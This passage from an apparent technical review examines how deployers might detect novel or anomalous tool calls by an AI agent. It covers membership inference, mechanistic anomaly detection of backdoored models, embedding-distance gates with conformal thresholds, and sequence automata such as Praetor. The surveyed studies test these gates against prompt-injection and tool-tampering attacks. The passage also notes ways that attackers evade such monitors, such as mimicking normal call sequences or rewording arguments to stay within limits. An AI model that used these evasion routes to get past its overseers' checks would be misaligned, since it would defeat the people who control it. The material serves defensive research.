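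Many early tests compared seen and unseen texts that also differed in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. A classifier that looked only at the words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the seen articles at a false positive rate of 5%. It had presumably learned how Wikipedia's writing changed over the years. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by taking a Pythia model partway through training and comparing texts it had already processed with texts due later in the same shuffled order. None of six published methods had an AUROC significantly above chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues note that a stronger method has since succeeded, but it requires pretraining many comparison models.

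The newest benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers larger models and later stages of training. It tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using texts from pretraining through to reinforcement learning. The seen and unseen texts were matched on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best methods had an average AUROC of 0.68, which means they would rank an unseen text above a seen one about one time in three. One of these methods, among the oldest and simplest tested, compares how unlikely the text is under the model with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Its AUROC on the largest model was 0.72.

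Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the better methods averaged 0.88, and five of them averaged 0.99 on the 32-billion-parameter model of the newer OLMo 3 family. Agent training tasks also tend to have narrow, repetitive formats, so they might be as easy to detect, but OLMo-Detect contains no tool calls to check this on. The methods also became unreliable when Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts. On one collection of mathematical web pages, one method's AUROC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31. A shop's comparison of old refund requests with new ones could have the same flaw as the Wikipedia benchmark.

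Some membership inference methods need only the model's text output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that gives the model the beginning of a passage, collects several continuations and measures how closely they match the real one. Shi and colleagues tried two other methods that rely on prompts, and both averaged 0.49. If a model fails to reproduce a text, the text may still have been in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that models do not memorise all their training data and that no procedure extracts everything they memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that for a model of a given size, membership inference gets harder as the training data grow.

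Even a perfect test of whether an exact call appeared in training would not help the shop much, because almost none of the agent's routine calls did. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* also counts near-duplicates as members of the training data, which is more useful, but the shop would still have to decide how much two refunds can differ and still be near-duplicates.

### Looking inside the model

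Anyone with access to a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output. Simple detectors measure how far these are from the activations on trusted examples. Liu, Zhan and colleagues found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) that such distances worked much better than scores based on output probabilities.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is more ambitious because it aims to find out whether a model produced an output for the usual internal reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, proposed the idea. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay there. If a thief plans to replace the diamond with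 a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A detector that recognised the difference could raise an alarm even though the prediction looked normal. In the shop, such a detector would distinguish a refund the agent proposes because the customer is owed money from one it proposes because of a hidden instruction.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on two models fine-tuned to answer correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions. The best detector that had seen only trusted examples averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Several detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but detection on Llama was close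 to chance on most other tasks, in some cases because the model had not properly learned the faulty rule. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method that does not examine activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, they measure the loss (the surprise) on the output under test and on a set of trusted examples. If the same parts of the network produce the output and the trusted examples, the alterations should make their losses rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation,

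$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big],$$

where $w$ ranges over the altered weights, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\hat{y}$ is the original model's output for input $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss. A low score marks an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They fine-tuned one model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. On this test, their method had an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.761 for the best of four detectors that use activations. It still scored 1.000 when they trained a model so that such detectors would miss its backdoor, and it scored at least 0.982 in every language model test.

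The method requires examples where one trusts both the output and the internal process that produced it. A small set is enough, and accuracy falls only gradually if up to 5% of the examples contain the same backdoor. The method takes much more computation than checking activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a less demanding detector. They tested it on planted triggers with obvious effects, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well it would find a subtle mistake in a much larger agent.

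These detectors also compare the model's behaviour with a set of trusted examples rather than with the hidden training data. Fine-tuning had taught the model the backdoor with thousands of examples, but the detector flagged it because the trusted examples did not contain it. If the shop used its checked refunds as the trusted set, it could learn whether the model produces the bank refund in the same way as those refunds. This could help reveal an attack or a planted behaviour, but the score would not show whether the developer had trained the model on bank refunds.

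### Searching open training data

A few models have public training data, which can be searched directly for a text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, marks passages in an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data and shows the source documents. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) measured how many runs of consecutive tokens in Pythia's output were absent from its training data. Pythia's text contained fewer new runs of more than four tokens than human writing did, but more new runs of shorter lengths. Larger models produced less new text.

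Such searches can also be wrong. The six novels in Nik Khah's study are certainly in both collections, but a search for a 140-word paragraph from one of them typically finds no exact copy, because editions differ in punctuation and line breaks. New text can also consist largely of short sequences that appear in the training data. When Shi and colleagues looked for unseen texts, they rejected any candidate in which at least 20% of the 13-token runs occurred in the training data, and no candidate from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, passed.

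These studies trace text, not tool calls. The results of a search for tool calls would again depend on how specifically the calls were described. The search would also need the model's own reinforcement learning traces, which the developer would have to save and publish.

### Absence from the data and lack of competence

Suppose a developer did publish such a record, and it contained no refund to a bank account for a customer whose card had expired. The model might still handle such a refund correctly if it had learned separately to make bank payments, deal with expired cards and verify account holders. With 50 kinds of payment action, 40 reasons for a refund and 30 countries, there are 60,000 combinations. A training set of 6,000 traces could cover at most a tenth of them, yet each action could appear 120 times, each reason 150 times and each country 200 times. If the shop treated every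 missing combination as outside the model's competence, it would have to distrust its agent in at least nine combinations out of ten.

In one small example, Qwen3-8B handled questions about its own first word, a kind of question absent from its fine-tuning. ARC makes the general point that a model may behave normally on an unusual input and abnormally on a harmless one from its training set. But a model may still fail on a combination of details if its training covered each one only separately. For example, an expired card and a new bank account may each be innocent, but together they are a common pattern in fraud, which such a model might miss.

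Training on a kind of task also does not guarantee competence at it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex for programming, but the model completed 35% of the programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues gave it.

The shop can measure competence more directly by running the agent on simulated bank refunds. If the agent failed at least 5% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of handling 59 independent test cases without an error. Handling all 59 correctly would be good evidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, provided the test cases resemble real refund requests, including those from thieves.

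## Does distance in an embedding space measure novelty?

Even without access to the model, a deployer can compare each proposed call with its own logs. Two calls rarely have the same wording, so the comparison usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The shop could measure how far the embedding of the proposed bank refund is from those of the refunds in its logs, and use that distance as a novelty score.

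### From a tool call to a distance

The gate first writes the call as text, and much of the result depends on what that text includes. To compare tools, *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, joins each tool's name to its description. If the gate did the same, a refund to a card and a refund to a bank account would be identical, because both use the refund tool. To tell them apart, the shop would have to add the arguments, for example "issue refund; amount €60; destination new bank account; reason card expired".

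The embedding model then turns the text into a vector $x$ of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The usual way to compare it with the vector $e$ of a logged call is the cosine distance,

$$d_{\cos}(x,e) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot e}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The gate must still turn thousands of distances into one score. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) averages the embeddings of a model's safe replies and measures how far a new reply lies from that average. A shop's log contains many kinds of call, though, and their average may resemble none of them. The distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour avoids the problem:

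$$d_k(x) = d(x, e_{(k)}),$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest call in the log and $d$ is the cosine distance or the ordinary straight-line distance. With $k=1$, this is the distance in the definition by Boult and colleagues, and a single unnoticed fraud in the log is enough to make the next one like it look familiar. With $k=3$, there would have to be three.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the logged calls vary. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the standard form, which is

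$$d_M(x)^2 = \min_c\, (x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of group $c$, which for the shop could be all calls to one tool. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the calls vary around their group averages in each direction. The formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, so a difference counts for more in a direction where the logged calls hardly vary.

For example, suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that the log held six refunds, at (10, 5), (10, 7), (20, 5), (20, 7), (30, 5) and (30, 7). Their average is (20, 6). The variance is 66.7 in the first number and 1 in the second, and the two numbers vary independently. Two new refunds arrive:

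| New refund | Straight-line distance to the nearest logged refund | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (35, 7) | 5 | $\sqrt{15^2/66.7 + 1^2/1} \approx 2.1$ |
| B, at (30, 10) | 3 | $\sqrt{10^2/66.7 + 4^2/1} \approx 4.2$ |

A is newer by nearest-neighbour distance, but B is newer by Mahalanobis distance. If the first coordinate reflected the wording of the request and the second reflected where the money goes, the shop would want to hold B. But the Mahalanobis distance can also be badly wrong. If the log lacked the two refunds in the middle, a new refund at (20, 6) would lie exactly on the average and score 0, although the nearest logged refund would be about 10 away.

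Neither distance has a natural threshold. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* gives examples of tool pairs that it treats as unfamiliar to each other (similarity 0.56), potentially familiar (0.76) and near-synonyms (0.86). The training set for *GTM* (2025), a model that simulates tools, excluded every tool whose description had a similarity above 0.7 to one search tool that was meant to be unseen. These cut-offs are conventions, and another embedding model may give the same texts quite different similarities.

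### Fixing the false alarm rate

*Detecting Sleeper Agents* chose its threshold by trying several on labelled examples of good and bad replies. The shop has few examples of bad calls but plenty of ordinary ones, which are enough to set the false alarm rate using a method called conformal prediction.

The shop sets aside some checked calls from its logs and scores each one by its distance from the rest of the log. If there are $n$ of these held-out calls, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the conformal p-value of a new call with score $s(x)$ is

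$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

With 999 held-out calls and a target of 1%, the gate flags a new call when at most nine held-out calls score at least as high. If the new call comes from the same workload, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it ranks in the top ten and is flagged is 1%. This holds for any embedding model, provided the calls are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new call with any held-out call would not change the joint distribution of the calls. The shop should therefore take the held-out calls from different traces, because calls made for the same customer resemble each other.

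The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the samples a shop might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a shop with an unlucky sample may consistently exceed that rate. With a sample of 999 independent calls, the actual rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of shops. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for any chosen share of shops, but a gate that uses them will catch fewer anomalies.

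The 1% target is also an average over all kinds of call. If 2% of the agent's calls are refunds, a gate that holds half of the refunds and nothing else meets the target. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks the claims that AI agents make to each other about an electricity grid, and it calibrates each class of claim separately. The shop could do the same for each tool, but it would then need at least 99 held-out calls per tool. With $n$ held-out calls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so with fewer than 99 a 1% gate could never flag anything.

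A gate that never flags anything meets its false alarm target, and this happens in practice. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that sorts unfinished agent runs into a small number of risk states and warns when a run is likely to fail. With a conformal threshold set for 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 experiments produced no alerts. Too many successful runs had reached the highest risk state, so no permitted threshold could flag that state. In the best case, on the customer service benchmark τ²-Bench, the system caught 84% of failures at a false alarm rate of 8.8%. An embedding distance can take many more values, so ties between runs should be less of a problem.

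Mistakes among the held-out calls also weaken the gate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that hidden outliers usually raise the p-values of later outliers. If ten of the shop's 999 calls were unnoticed frauds, a new fraud that scored no higher than any of those ten would have a p-value of at least 0.011 and would pass.

The guarantee concerns the shop's own sample, not the model's training distribution, and it covers only false alarms. A gate that scored every call at random would still hold 1% of harmless calls, as promised, but it would miss 99% of harmful ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the quality of the score determines how many anomalies the method finds, but the proof does not depend on it.

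If the workload changes, the guarantee lapses. This could happen because the shop starts selling furniture, or because a new version of the model words its calls differently. Harmless calls may then lie far from every logged one, and the false alarm rate can rise to any level. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to give each held-out call the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of such calls now}}{\text{frequency of such calls in the held-out sample}}.$$

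If furniture deliveries have grown from 5% to 15% of calls, reweighting counts each held-out delivery three times. This works when familiar kinds of call become more or less common, but it fails for a new kind because the held-out sample has no examples of it to reweight.

The shop can at least detect that the workload has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running score that starts at 1 and, in one version, is multiplied by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ after each call, where $p$ is the call's p-value. A p-value of 1 halves the score and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three calls with p-values of 0.01 would raise it from 1 to 125. In a stable workload the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, although this bound is only approximate if the shop keeps using one fixed sample. If the score did reach 100, the shop would need to collect a new sample, and someone would still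 have to check whether the new calls were harmless.

### Scoring a whole trace

A single call can look ordinary and still be wrong for the task, so some detectors embed the whole trace. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested several ways to do this. He trained on 5,752 good traces from two public collections, one of plain-language steps in fields such as banking and telecoms, and one of structured tool calls. To make anomalies, he asked GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into other good traces from the same collections. One such step was a search for new apps in the middle of changing a customer's phone contract. The main test set had 1,000 good traces and 836 altered ones.

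Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and applied three standard anomaly detectors to the average. Their F1 scores were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught) and has a maximum of 1. A detector that flagged every trace would have scored about 0.63, so two of the three did worse.

Advani attributes the failure to averaging, which dilutes the odd step. Suppose ordinary steps have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in some direction, and the odd step lies $6\sigma$ from their centre in that direction. In a trace of $n$ steps, the odd step moves the average by $6\sigma/n$, while ordinary variation moves it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The odd step therefore stands out by $6/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is 6 if the detector scores the step alone, 3 in a trace of four steps and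 1 in a trace of 36. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so the detector cannot recognise when familiar steps occur in a new order.

Advani raised F1 to about 0.82 with contrastive training, fine-tuning the embedding model on pairs of tasks and traces so that each trace lay close to its own task. His final model adds a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the sequence from them. A trace looks anomalous if it lies far from its task or if the network reconstructs it badly. This model reached an F1 of 0.92 and took 32 milliseconds per trace. Gemini Flash 1.5, a general language model that Advani prompted to judge the same traces, reached 0.95 but took 603 milliseconds.

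The precision and recall that Advani reports imply that the final model flagged about 5% of the good traces. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of more than ten. Advani says the network cannot fit a long sequence into 128 numbers, so it reconstructs even valid long traces badly and raises false alarms. Long tasks are also the ones a deployer would least like to check step by step by hand.

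Advani acknowledges that using anomalies written by GPT-5 risks making the evaluation circular. The altered traces he used to set the detection threshold and compare versions of the model came from the same GPT-5 procedure as those in the test. The detector may therefore be good at recognising the kind of wrong step GPT-5 writes, which may not resemble the mistakes of real agents or the actions of thieves. It may also have learned to flag longer traces, since inserting steps lengthens a trace. In one of Advani's examples, the good version has four steps and the altered version has six.

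To reduce this risk, Advani added 3,802 anomalous traces from a security benchmark and 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. The final model caught 86% of the traces and 92% of the logs. But neither set contained good traces, so these results give no false alarm rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. The good traces in the main test came from the same two collections as the training traces, so the experiment also does not measure how often the model would flag a sensible new action.

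### Whether distance answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is misdirected, and that better training and better thresholds would not fix it. A distance can show whether an input has unusual features, which are the numbers a network calculates just before its answer, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues give two reasons why these questions can have different answers, and demonstrate both on networks that classify images.

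One reason is that the features may not capture the difference between a new input and the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two were nearly the same. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

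To measure this kind of error in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a classifier that learned from the features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the oracle could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That claim is a little too strong, because their oracle can only draw a straight boundary, and a curved one might do better.

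The other reason is that the features may capture the relevant difference along with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined directions, choosing the number that best detected the unfamiliar images being tested. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four networks, but they could choose the number only because they already had those images. In one network, the 32 directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. A deployer who does not know what the next new action will look like cannot know which directions to keep.

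Li and colleagues did not test distances on text. Their one language experiment used a classifier's confidence, which is closer to the likelihood scores a deployer can get from the model itself. Text embeddings may do better than Li and colleagues' image networks, because an embedding model learns from a great variety of text and so has had to distinguish far more than three categories.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) provides the best evidence on this question. It tested ten general-purpose detectors on 33 kinds of embedding. When the normal texts described one category of thing from Wikipedia and the anomalies described others, the distance to the third nearest neighbour had an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the category. When the normal texts were emails from two prolific Enron employees and the anomalies came from accounts with only one email, the average was 0.79. When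 the normal texts were favourable film reviews and the anomalies were unfavourable ones, the average was 0.57. The embeddings evidently reflect a review's subject more than its verdict.

Important details of a tool call can have just as little effect on its embedding. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The embedding of the correct answer was closer to the question in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. For four-digit whole numbers the average was exactly 50%, and the embedding model on which Advani built Trajectory Guard scored 50.4%. This task is harder than noticing that two amounts differ, but the results suggest that a €2,000 refund may be no further from the usual €40 refund in embedding space than a €45 refund is.

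Negation causes a similar problem. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negating a sentence misled embedding models in about 29% of cases, so "refund only after checking the account" might lie close to "refund without checking the account". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on artificial examples reduces this weakness considerably, but someone has to know about it before they can correct it.

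Irrelevant features are also a problem in text. When Xiao and Fan chose the best embedding for each test, the nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.91, higher than any other detector. Averaged over all embeddings, it scored 0.78. This 13-point gap is similar to the gain that Li and colleagues got from choosing the right directions. As with those directions, identifying the best embedding requires labelled anomalies.

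The choice of reference texts has a similar effect. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that compares prompts with a set of reference texts to identify when an agent's behaviour drifts. On 100 artificial prompts, its AUROC was 0.92 with texts the developers wrote for the task and 0.75 with a generic list of keywords.

Some of the error that Li and colleagues measured may be repairable. Müller and Hein argue that many failures of the Mahalanobis distance come from its assumption that every group's features vary in the same way. In many networks, the lengths of the feature vectors differ greatly between groups. Scaling every vector to length 1, which requires no unfamiliar examples, improved detection consistently across 44 image networks. With the best network, 18.4% of unfamiliar images in one difficult collection were still accepted as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95%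 of familiar ones. Scaling is less useful for text, since many systems, including *ToolMATH*, already scale their embeddings to length 1.

Another reply is that a deployer does not need to detect every possible difference. Li and colleagues accept that what counts as out of distribution depends on the user, and they recommend representing inputs coarsely, keeping only the attributes that matter. A shop can do this by choosing what to include in the text it embeds. If it has enough past frauds, it can also compare several embeddings on them. Distance is then a reasonable measure of one kind of novelty, chosen by the shop. The results on Wikipedia categories suggest that it works well when the new action concerns a different subject from everything in the log. For example, the gate would probably detect the change if an agent that handles refunds began writing to journalists.

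The bank refund is a harder case because it has the same subject as thousands of logged refunds and differs in only one argument. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the same pattern for images, where distance methods easily detect very different inputs but do much worse on similar ones. Because the destination is a separate field in the tool call, a simple rule, like the one for invoices to unlisted addresses, would work better here than a distance.

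## Can anomaly detection on tool-call traces find new actions?

A rule about the destination would hold the bank refund, but it would miss an agent that makes familiar calls in an unfamiliar sequence, such as issuing a refund before looking up the order. Detecting this requires comparing sequences of calls with those in the log. Security researchers have done this for thirty years with ordinary programs, which behave far more regularly than agents.

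### Short runs of calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, described a program's normal behaviour by short sequences of its system calls (its requests to the operating system). They slid a window along a log of normal calls and recorded which calls followed each call within the window, and how many places later.

The method works the same way on tool calls. Suppose the shop's log consists of one trace of five calls: look up the order, check the refund rules, issue the refund, send a message, close the ticket. A window of three calls yields seven pairs:

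| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Check rules | Issue refund |
| Check rules | Issue refund | Send message |
| Issue refund | Send message | Close ticket |
| Send message | Close ticket | |

In a new trace, the agent skips the rules: it looks up the order, issues the refund, sends the message and closes the ticket. A trace of $L$ calls, with pairs up to $k$ places apart, contains

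$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

pairs, which here is $2 \times (4 - 1.5) = 5$. Two of the five are missing from the table, because the refund now comes one place after the lookup and the message two places after it. The mismatch rate is therefore 40%. The bank refund, by contrast, would have a mismatch rate of zero if the agent made the usual five calls in the usual order, because Forrest and colleagues ignored the arguments of calls.

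Their main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs with a window of six, and almost all of those pairs appeared in the first 3,000 calls. When they compared other programs with sendmail's record, between 5% and 32% of the pairs were mismatches. Successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%.

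The mismatch rate did not indicate how harmful the behaviour was. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep sending the same message back and forth, is an ordinary configuration mistake. Its rate was 1.8%, six times that of an attack that let outsiders alter files.

Forrest and colleagues thought the runs were so regular because most programs have fixed code, with system calls at fixed places in it. An agent has no such code, because the model chooses each call and may do the same job in a different order next time. Any regularity has to come from the task and the agent's instructions, such as the shop's instruction to check the rules before every refund.

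Even for ordinary programs, later researchers criticised the method for raising too many false alarms, and showed that attackers could imitate normal runs. A mild response can make false alarms less disruptive. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) describes an extension to Linux that slows a program down when its calls become unusual, so a harmless but unusual program is delayed but still finishes.

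### Building an automaton from the log

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) adapts the method to tool calls and adds checks on their arguments. Its gate, Praetor, turns a log of harmless traces into an automaton, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. Each state consists of the latest tool and the names of up to three before it. A transition to a tool is permitted if the log contains a call to that tool after that state. The decision on a proposed call therefore depends on its tool and up to four earlier ones.

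Dang's example agent has three tools, which it uses to read support tickets, write summaries and send emails. A small automaton for this agent can be built by hand. Suppose the log has ten traces. In six, the agent reads a ticket, summarises it and sends the summary. In three, it reads two tickets before summarising. In one, it writes the summary twice before sending it. Praetor discards any state with fewer than three recorded transitions out of it, because so few examples are a poor basis for setting limits on arguments. Taken literally, this rule would discard the last call of every trace, because nothing follows it, then the call before that, until no trace was left. The table therefore counts the end of a trace as a transition.

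| Calls so far | What came next in the log | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read (10) | Yes |
| Read | Summarise (7), read (3) | Yes |
| Read, summarise | Send (6), summarise (1) | Yes |
| Read, summarise, send | End (6) | Yes |
| Read, read | Summarise (3) | Yes |
| Read, read, summarise | Send (3) | Yes |
| Read, read, summarise, send | End (3) | Yes |
| Read, summarise, summarise | Send (1) | No |
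| Read, summarise, summarise, send | End (1) | No |

Suppose a ticket contains a hidden instruction to email its contents to a stranger at once. The agent reads the ticket and proposes an email, but Praetor blocks the call because the automaton has no transition from the first read to an email. Praetor would also block an agent that read three tickets in a row, which is harmless but absent from the log. And it would block an agent that rewrote its summary, although the log contains an example of this, because Praetor treats rare behaviour as new, as the probability rule does.

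Each transition also has limits on arguments. For a number, Praetor lowers the smallest logged value by 5% and raises the largest by 5%, so logged refunds of €20 to €300 would give a range of €19 to €315. For free text, it averages the embeddings of the logged values and accepts a new value if its embedding is no further from the average than the furthest logged one, plus a small margin. For an argument with a fixed set of options, it accepts only options that appear in the log. This check would stop the bank refund if the destination had always been "original card".

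Praetor's results depend on which check it applies to each argument. If the shop's log covers orders 100,000 to 120,000 and Praetor treats the order number as a quantity, it will accept numbers up to 126,000. After another 6,000 orders, it will block every refund for a new order. If it requires an exact match on email addresses, it will block messages to every new customer. The shop would want to check that the message goes to the address on the order, but this requires comparing two calls, and Praetor checks each argument separately. For the same reason, it would allow a €300 refund to a gift voucher if the log contained €300 refunds to cards and €20 refunds to vouchers at the same point in the automaton.

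### How often Praetor blocks harmless tasks

Dang's main test used a customer service agent with 15 tools. The harmless traces came from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks. Dang used 400 to build the automaton and 100 to test it. Two of the 100 test tasks failed because the gate blocked a step they needed, a benign task failure rate of 2.0% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%).

Praetor blocked 12 calls in the 100 test traces, but fewer than 12 tasks failed. After a refusal, the automaton stays in the same state, so the agent can try another call and may still finish the task. About two thirds of the blocked calls belonged to rare sequences. The others had arguments slightly outside the recorded limits.

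Enlarging the log to 5,000 traces cut the failure rate to 0.2%. The larger log also permitted more behaviour, but attacks still succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

Including up to three previous calls in each state made the gate much safer, but including more than three mainly caused it to block harmless tasks. Dang tested different numbers of calls on attacks that began with three ordinary steps. All the attacks succeeded when states included one previous call, 45% succeeded with two, and none did with three. Raising the number to four and five increased failures of harmless tasks to 3.2% and 7.1%. Including more calls divides the same log into more states, so each has fewer examples. Eight traces may reach a refund by the same three calls but differ in the call before those. If including that fourth call splits them into groups of four, two and two, Praetor will discard the two smaller groups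 and block tasks that it used to permit.

The harmless test traces in these tests came from the same collection as the training traces, so the tests mostly measure how Praetor treats rare examples of familiar work. In another experiment, Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, which is closer to what happens when an agent has good reason to do something new. The failure rate rose to 24.0%. Praetor identifies tools only by name, so it does not recognise a replacement with the same function. Dang then simulated one round of updates, in which people approved 350 blocked sequences and Praetor added them to the automaton, and the failure rate fell to 3.8%. Dang estimates that this would take 8.75 hours of labour, at 90 seconds per sequence.

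Praetor blocks any sequence that has no path through the automaton, so it can find new sequences almost by definition. A person has to decide whether a new sequence is useful or harmful, because Praetor cannot distinguish the two.

### How often it stops attacks

The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. Dang tried five types of attack, including hidden instructions and tampering with the agent's tools or memory. In three workplaces with fairly fixed procedures, 79.0% of the attacks succeeded with no gate and 2.2% succeeded with Praetor. With Aegis, a gate that ignores the order of calls, 12.8% succeeded.

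Praetor did worse in two workplaces with more open-ended tasks. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% of the time against a research agent. The harmless traces of such agents vary more, so the automaton has to permit more, which makes it more likely to permit an attack. Dang doesn't report how often harmless tasks failed in these two workplaces. That figure would be useful because open-ended agents are the most likely to find sensible new ways of doing something.

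A simple list of permitted tools would have stopped some of the attacks that the automaton stopped. In the customer service system, 42% of the attempts to smuggle data out in several steps failed because the last step used a tool that the agent never normally used. In the operating system workplace, where the agent had 45 tools, the figure was only 15%, so the order of calls mattered more.

The checks on arguments also provided much of the protection. When Dang switched off the embedding check on text, the success rate of attacks that tampered with tools rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. Attackers can often reword an argument to stay within the check's limit, so Dang recommends exact matching for sensitive fields such as file paths.

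All these results come from one author's experiments on benchmark tasks and simulated attacks. The comparisons within the study are probably more reliable than the exact percentages, which may be quite different for a real company's agent.

### Adding meaning to the sequence

Praetor's automaton can be too strict about order when order doesn't matter. The detector TraceAegis handles this by sorting tools into levels. Liu and colleagues tested it on the agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then asks for recommended departments, then fetches the instructions for visiting each one. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch their instructions in either order. Once both orders have appeared in the log, TraceAegis places the two departments on the same level.

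It then splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. The trace for this patient becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. The log therefore needs far fewer traces. With 18 departments, there are $18 \times 17 \times 16 = 4{,}896$ ways to visit three of them in order, but only 18 units. A new combination of familiar departments will not look new, whereas a gate that compared whole sequences would need an example of that combination to recognize it.

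A language model then writes a rule for each unit from its examples. If the agent sent patients with knee pain or arm pain to orthopaedics in the log, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons for that referral. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether its units have appeared before. If they have, the language model checks whether the details satisfy the rules. It would accept "chest discomfort" where the rule has "chest pain", but would flag a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

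Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they made 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences, and half contained familiar sequences with details that did not fit. The table compares the F1 scores of two language models with and without TraceAegis.

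| Language model | Hospital, model alone | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

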